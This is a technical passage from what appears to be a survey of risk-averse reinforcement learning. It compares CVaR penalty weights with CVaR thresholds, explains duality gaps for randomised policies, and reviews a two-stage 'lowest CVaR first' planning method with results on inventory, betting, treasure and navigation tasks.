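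A weight copes well with changes that affect every option. Roadworks that add 10 minutes to all three routes add 15 to each total, so the driver stays on route B, whereas a fixed limit of 50 minutes would force a switch to C. If roadworks slow only route C, from 40 minutes to 45, a driver with λ = 1 moves from C to B, because C's total rises from 80 to 90 and B's is 80.2. A driver with a limit of 47 minutes would stay on C, however much expected time B would save. A weight fixes how much extra expected time the driver will accept for each minute cut from the CVaR, and lets the CVaR vary, whereas a threshold caps the CVaR and lets that trade-off vary.

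The drawback of this flexibility is that the user learns the CVaR only after solving the problem. For the driver, λ = 0.25 gives a CVaR of 70 minutes, λ = 0.27 gives 50, and nothing changes again until λ = 0.98. A general bound helps a little. At weight λ, the chosen policy's total is no higher than that of the lowest-CVaR policy, so its CVaR is at most β_min + ΔV/λ, where ΔV is the gap in expected cost between the lowest-CVaR policy and the lowest-cost one. For the three routes, this bound is 40 + 15/λ. A weight of 3 therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 45, although any weight above 0.98 would be enough.

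The effect of a weight is hard to judge in advance. In an example from Petrik and Subramanian (2012), *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, an investor trades shares in large, medium and small companies and can also hold cash. The objective puts 80% of the weight on the expected result and 20% on the average over the worst 70% of outcomes, a setting they call mildly risk-averse. The resulting policy keeps about 90% of the money in cash. Its average return is about 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for cash alone and 5.4% for the policy that ignores risk.

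Part of the reason may be that they apply the weighting at every step, which makes the measure nested. Three independent journeys on route A have a total static CVaR of about 167 minutes, but their nested CVaR is 210, as if the bad days always coincided. The same weight therefore produces more caution when it multiplies a nested CVaR. They did not run the static version, so the size of this effect in the portfolio is unknown.

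*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that run indefinitely. Its objective is the CVaR of the cost of a single period once the system has reached a steady state, plus λ times the average cost per period. For a commuter, this CVaR is the average cost over the worst 10% of days across many years, and it is the same whether the bad days are scattered or all fall in one month. The algorithm learns from one uninterrupted run, and the average-cost term only adds λC(x, a) to the cost it records at each step.

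Their guarantee is local. If the policy comes close enough to a locally optimal one late enough in training, it converges to that one, and they suggest trying several starting policies. Every weight has a best policy, but a local search may not find it. In the three-route example, the search can get stuck at route A whatever the weight.

Weights also need converting between papers. Petrik and Subramanian multiply the mean by 1 − λ and CVaR by λ, while Wang and colleagues multiply the mean by λ and leave CVaR alone. In the objective at the start of this section, a weight of 0.25 selects route A. The same weight in Petrik and Subramanian's form is equivalent to λ = 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 in our objective, which selects route B. In Wang and colleagues' form it is equivalent to λ = 4 in our objective, which selects route C.

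### When a weight and a threshold are interchangeable

In any problem, every weight corresponds to some threshold. Suppose a policy minimises the weighted total and has a CVaR of 50. Any policy with a lower mean cost must have a CVaR above 50, or its total would be lower. The policy is therefore also the best one under the constraint β = 50.

The reverse, that every threshold corresponds to some weight, requires a further assumption. It holds for convex problems, where any two choices can be blended and the blend is at least as good as their average in both cost and risk. For example, a courier with a large consignment can send a share w of the parcels by route A and the rest by route B, and cares about the average delivery time. If delays on the two routes are independent, long delays seldom coincide. Sending half the parcels each way then gives a mean of 27.6 minutes and a CVaR of 55.1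 minutes, below the 60 halfway between the two routes' CVaRs.

Investors can also blend options by dividing their money among them. Costa, Gadat and Huang (2024), in *CV@R penalized portfolio optimization with biased stochastic mirror descent*, choose fixed portfolio shares using the equivalence between a CVaR limit and a penalty weight. They state that each feasible limit has a matching weight, which falls as the limit rises, but that the relationship between the two is "unknown and challenging to obtain". They therefore solve the weighted problem for several weights and plot expected return against CVaR, so an investor with a given limit can find the corresponding point on the curve.

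Hu and colleagues prove the equivalence for an investor who trades continuously, even when some risks cannot be offset by any traded asset. Let v(u) be the lowest expected cost after loosening the limit by u. Because strategies can be blended, v is convex. Suppose some strategy with finite cost stays below the limit by a margin δ > 0 (the Slater condition). Then v is finite for slightly tighter limits as well as looser ones, so some straight line touches its graph at u = 0 and never rises above it. The matching weight λ* is the negative of that line's slope. No strategy can have a lower weighted total at λ* than the constrained optimum, because its cost would then lie below the line at its level of risk.

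The margin δ rules out a threshold of exactly β_min, where a matching weight may not exist. Suppose moving a distance x away from the safest portfolio lowers the expected cost by x and raises CVaR from 10 to 10 + x². The weighted objective is then lowest at x = 1/(2λ). A threshold of 10.25 allows x up to 0.5, which matches λ = 1. A threshold of 10 allows only x = 0, which no finite λ gives. Costa and colleagues overlook this case when they state the equivalence for every feasible threshold.

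Even when the best values are equal, the weight may not determine the strategy. With a limit of 60, the courier should send two thirds of the parcels by A, for a mean of 26.7 minutes. The matching weight is 0.174, but at that weight every split that sends between 18% and 100% by A has the same total, so the limit is still needed to determine the split. Hu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the expected cost is strictly convex, which makes the best strategy at each weight unique. Their algorithm searches for λ* by bisection. It solves the problem for a trial weight, compares the CVaR with the limit, and raises or lowers the weight accordingly. In one of their four experiments, large trades worsen the price in a way that breaks the convexity, so the convergence proof does not apply.

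### Why the exchange fails for policies

A driver can't take half of each route, so the closest equivalent is a lottery, such as tossing a coin each morning. The average journey is 27.6 minutes, the same as for the courier who splits the parcels, but the CVaR is 62 minutes. That is above the halfway figure of 60, whereas the courier's was below it.

The reason lies in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed ν, the expression ν + 𝔼[max(Z − ν, 0)]/(1 − α) is linear in the probabilities, so its value for a lottery is the weighted average of its values for the two routes. CVaR is the smallest of these values over all ν, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. In concrete terms, route A on its own uses ν = 20, which gives 70. A lottery has to use one ν for both routes, and with a fair coin the best is 28. At ν = 28, route B's value is still 50 but A's is 74. Taking A with probability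 p therefore gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=50+24p,\qquad \text{mean}=30.2-5.2p,$$

for p up to about 0.95. At that point the CVaR is 72.7 minutes, higher than for route A alone. Beyond it, ν = 20 becomes the better choice and the CVaR falls back to 70.

Even a little exploration can raise a policy's CVaR. In a small test model, Wang and colleagues' algorithm still picked each unfavoured action at least 1.3% of the time after a million steps. The CVaR of its policies averaged 0.81, against 0.73 for the deterministic policy it had identified. It is therefore better to switch exploration off before comparing such a policy with a CVaR limit.

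With a limit of 60 minutes, the best lottery has 50 + 24p = 60, so p is about 0.417 and the mean is 28.03 minutes. For any weight λ, the lowest value of V + λ(CVaR − 60) over all policies is a lower bound on the best mean under the limit, because the penalty is never positive for a policy that meets the limit. The highest of these bounds, called the dual bound, is 27.6 minutes, at λ = 0.26. In a convex problem it would equal 28.03, but here it is 0.43 minutes lower, and this difference is the duality gap.

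At λ = 0.26, routes A and B both have a weighted total of 43.2, while the lottery's total is 43.6. At any other weight, at least one of the routes still has a lower total than the lottery. So no weight on CVaR selects the lottery, even though it is the best policy for a limit of 60. A driver who relies on weights and needs a CVaR of at most 60 ends up on route B and spends 2.2 minutes a day more than necessary.

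This does not contradict the weight of 0.217 that the same lottery implied in the discussion of the driver's attitude to risk, because that figure holds only if ν stays at 28. The problem is then linear, and A, B and the lottery all tie. If ν can change too, route A with ν = 20 has a total of 40.2 at that weight, below the lottery's 41.0. The lottery is therefore only a local saddle point of the Lagrangian. Chow and colleagues aim for a local saddle point, which is enough to make a policy locally optimal under the constraint, so the duality gap does not contradict their theory.

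A penalty weight can also rule out options for drivers who refuse to randomise. Suppose a ring road takes 36 minutes on 90% of days and 45 on the other 10%, for a mean of 36.9 and a CVaR of 45. With a CVaR limit of 45, it is the best single route, since C averages 40. But the ring road beats B only if λ is above 1.34 and beats C only if λ is below 0.62, so no weight selects it.

### Combining a cautious policy with a bold one

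Chow and colleagues suggest combining a cautious policy with the risk-neutral one to match the threshold. The same concavity applies when the combination has to be a lottery. Some lottery meets the limit exactly, but its probabilities have to come from simulating the lottery itself. For a limit of 60 minutes, interpolating between the CVaRs of A and B gives a lottery that takes each route half the time, and its CVaR would be two minutes over the limit.

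Meeting the threshold exactly also doesn't show that a policy is good. Suppose the cautious policy is route C. Taking A with probability p and C otherwise gives a CVaR of 40 + 40p and a mean of 40 − 15p. With p = 0.5, this meets the limit of 60 exactly and has a mean of 32.5 minutes. Always taking B is better on both measures, with a mean of 30.2 minutes and a CVaR of 50, and the best lottery has a mean of 28.03 minutes.

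The firm must also toss the coin again for each run. If it tosses once and then uses the winning policy for years, the worst days will average either 70 minutes or 50, not 60. The driver must also judge the risk before the coin lands, because a driver who applies the limit again afterwards will refuse to take A, whose CVaR is 70.

### Lowest CVaR first

With a very large λ, the expected cost only decides between policies with the same CVaR. Rigter and colleagues target this limit directly by minimising expected cost subject to CVaR being equal to its lowest achievable value, β_min. In an MDP with finitely many states and runs of bounded length, a large enough finite λ would give the same policy, but the user doesn't know how large it must be. In the junction example, any λ above 0.05 is enough.

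The method is useful only if several policies share the lowest CVaR. This happens in the junction example with the main road and the side road, where the lowest achievable CVaR at α = 0.9 is 62 minutes. Achieving it requires taking the side road after a slow start. After a quick start, both roads keep the day out of the tail, so either choice gives the same CVaR.

Rigter and colleagues proceed in two stages.

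1. Find a policy with the lowest CVaR. They use the 2015 method that tracks the tail share, in which an opponent shifts all the probability to the worst runs. Simulating the resulting policy many times gives an estimate of its VaR.
2. Follow this policy until the run reaches a point to which the opponent assigns no probability. From there, switch to the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that can't push the total above the VaR.

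For the second stage, they compute the cost of each action in the worst case, Q_worst(x, a), assuming that every later transition goes as badly as possible and that the decision-maker then acts to limit the damage. If the run has cost c so far, an action is allowed when

$$c+Q_{\mathrm{worst}}(x,a)\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha.$$

Solving an ordinary MDP whose state includes the running cost then gives the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that use only allowed actions. At the junction, the VaR is 62. The rule allows the main road after a quick start, when the total is at most 40, but not after a slow one, when it could reach 70. This gives the same policy as before, with a mean of 36.4 minutes.

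The first stage alone would give the same CVaR, 62, but a worse mean, 38. Once the opponent assigns a run no probability, the tail share is zero, and the 2015 method then minimises the worst possible cost. After a quick start, it therefore takes the side road to avoid a 40-minute journey, even though that journey would not have counted as a bad day.

Their example has the same structure. A run moves to one of two states, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The less likely state leads to a cost of 10, so the lowest possible CVaR for the worst 10% is 10. The likely state has three actions. Action c sometimes leads to a total of 20, which would raise the CVaR. Actions d and e both keep the total at or below 10. The 2015 method chooses e, which has the lowest worst-case cost, and the two-stage method chooses d, which has a lower expected cost.

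### Results on four tasks

Rigter and colleagues compared three methods: minimising CVaR alone, lowest CVaR first, and minimising expected cost alone. They ran each policy 20,000 times. In the inventory task, a shop orders stock over ten periods while demand drifts up and down. The cost is 400 minus the profit, so a cost above 400 is a loss. In the betting game, a gambler starts with 5 units and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds, with a small chance of a jackpot that pays ten times the bet. The cost is 100 minus the final sum. In the treasure task, a submarine that goes further may find more but risks running out of time. In the navigation task, a car crosses Los Angeles, with journey times based on data from 263 traffic sensors.

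| Task | Tail | Mean, CVaR only | Mean, lowest CVaR first | Mean, expected cost only | CVaR, lowest CVaR first | CVaR, expected cost only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Worst 2% | 286.18 | 250.38 | 235.62 | 386.92 | 416.42 |
| Inventory | Worst 20% | 272.51 | 250.08 | 235.62 | 360.29 | 370.54 |
| Betting | Worst 2% | 95 | 95 | 58.26 | 95 | 100 |
| Betting | Worst 20% | 82.95 | 75.63 | 58.26 | 91.86 | 97.36 |
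| Treasure | Worst 2% | 402.74 | 352.06 | 315.15 | 502.98 | 575 |
| Treasure | Worst 20% | 349.45 | 340.12 | 315.15 | 422.80 | 453.07 |
| Navigation (minutes) | Worst 2% | 167.35 | 164.14 | 120.19 | 211.16 | 315.99 |
| Navigation (minutes) | Worst 20% | 134.12 | 132.77 | 120.19 | 171.58 | 217.86 |

On every task, the two-stage method's CVaR matched that of minimising CVaR alone to within sampling error. Where the second stage has any effect, it therefore improves the average result without measurably worsening CVaR. On the inventory task with CVaR taken over the worst 2% of runs, it raised the average profit from 114 to 150. The shop that ignores risk averaged 164, but it lost an average of 16 in its worst 2% of runs, while the two-stage method made 13, which is worth the lower average profit.

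Putting the lowest CVaR first is less attractive in the betting game. To protect the worst 2% of runs, the gambler never bets and always keeps 5 units. The risk-neutral policy ends with an average of almost 42 units but loses everything in its worst 2% of runs. The lowest-CVaR policy thus gives up almost 37 units on average to save 5 in the tail, or about 7.3 units per unit of CVaR. On the navigation task, it adds 0.42 minutes to the average journey for each minute of CVaR it saves, as the average rises from 120 minutes to 164 and the CVaR of the worst 2% falls from 316 to 211. The average performance given up per unit of CVaR therefore differs by a factor of 17 between the two tasks, even though both use the same rule.

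The saving in the navigation task was only about three minutes. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022), a thesis that includes this work, reports that the saving was zero for some pairs of start and destination. A saving is possible only if a run reaches a point where the decision-maker can take a risk and still be certain to finish below the VaR. In the betting game with CVaR taken over the worst 20% of outcomes, a jackpot creates such a point, and the gambler then bets aggressively where the CVaR-only policy stops. Heavy traffic late in a drive leaves few such points.

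### Choices that remain

The method always has a solution and doesn't require computing β_min beforehand. But it fixes the threshold at the most cautious end of the binding zone. In the three-route example, it selects C, the only route with a CVaR of 40, so the driver spends 40 minutes every day to avoid a two-hour journey that would occur on one day in twenty. A user who wants moderate caution can ask for it only by changing α.

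Without a threshold, α has to set both which outcomes count as bad and how cautious the policy is. Changing the tail from the worst 2% to the worst 20% cuts the mean on the navigation task from 164 minutes to 133, and the gambler goes from never betting to sometimes betting. At α = 0.8 the driver takes route B instead of C. A user could pick α by comparing the policies, but α would then no longer reflect which days the user thinks of as bad.

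The first stage also relies on the 2015 decomposition, which Hau and colleagues refuted and which, as Godbout and Durand explain, can underestimate a policy's CVaR of cost. The policy it returns may therefore not have the lowest CVaR. Switching in the second stage still can't raise the CVaR if ν equals the VaR of that policy, because a run that stays at or below ν has no excess. But if the simulation overestimates the VaR, the second stage allows actions that it should exclude.

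The method can also handle ties badly. Suppose the driver must choose between two roads that both take 50 minutes on the worst 10% of days. On other days, one takes 28 minutes and the other 35. Both have a CVaR of 50, so the first stage may return either, and the driver cannot switch after setting off. The driver could end up on the slower road, although the method is supposed to find the lowest mean.

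Bäuerle and Ott's augmented MDP avoids both problems. For the best ν, it finds the actions with the smallest expected excess at each state and running cost, and the planner breaks ties by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. At the junction with ν = 62, neither road has any expected excess after a quick start, so the tie-break selects the main road. If several values of ν are equally good, the planner compares the resulting expected costs. This method is exact but requires a search over ν.

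The two-stage method took about 13.5 hours on the inventory task, compared with 5.5 for minimising CVaR alone, but it increased the running time by about 30% or less on the other tasks. The method has to cover the whole state space to guarantee that CVaR stays optimal, and Rigter doubts that it can be combined with sampling methods or reinforcement learning. For larger problems, Rigter suggests in the thesis that a weighted combination of CVaR and expected value may be more sensible.

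A user who finds the result too cautious might allow a margin, such as any CVaR up to 10% above the minimum. This margin is itself a threshold, with the same sudden changes. A percentage margin also depends on where the cost scale starts. In the inventory task, 10% above the minimum of 386.92 is 425.6, which is higher than the CVaR of the policy that ignores risk, so the constraint would have no effect. If the task is measured in profit instead, the worst 2% of runs earn 13.1 on average, and a 10% margin would allow only 1.3 less.
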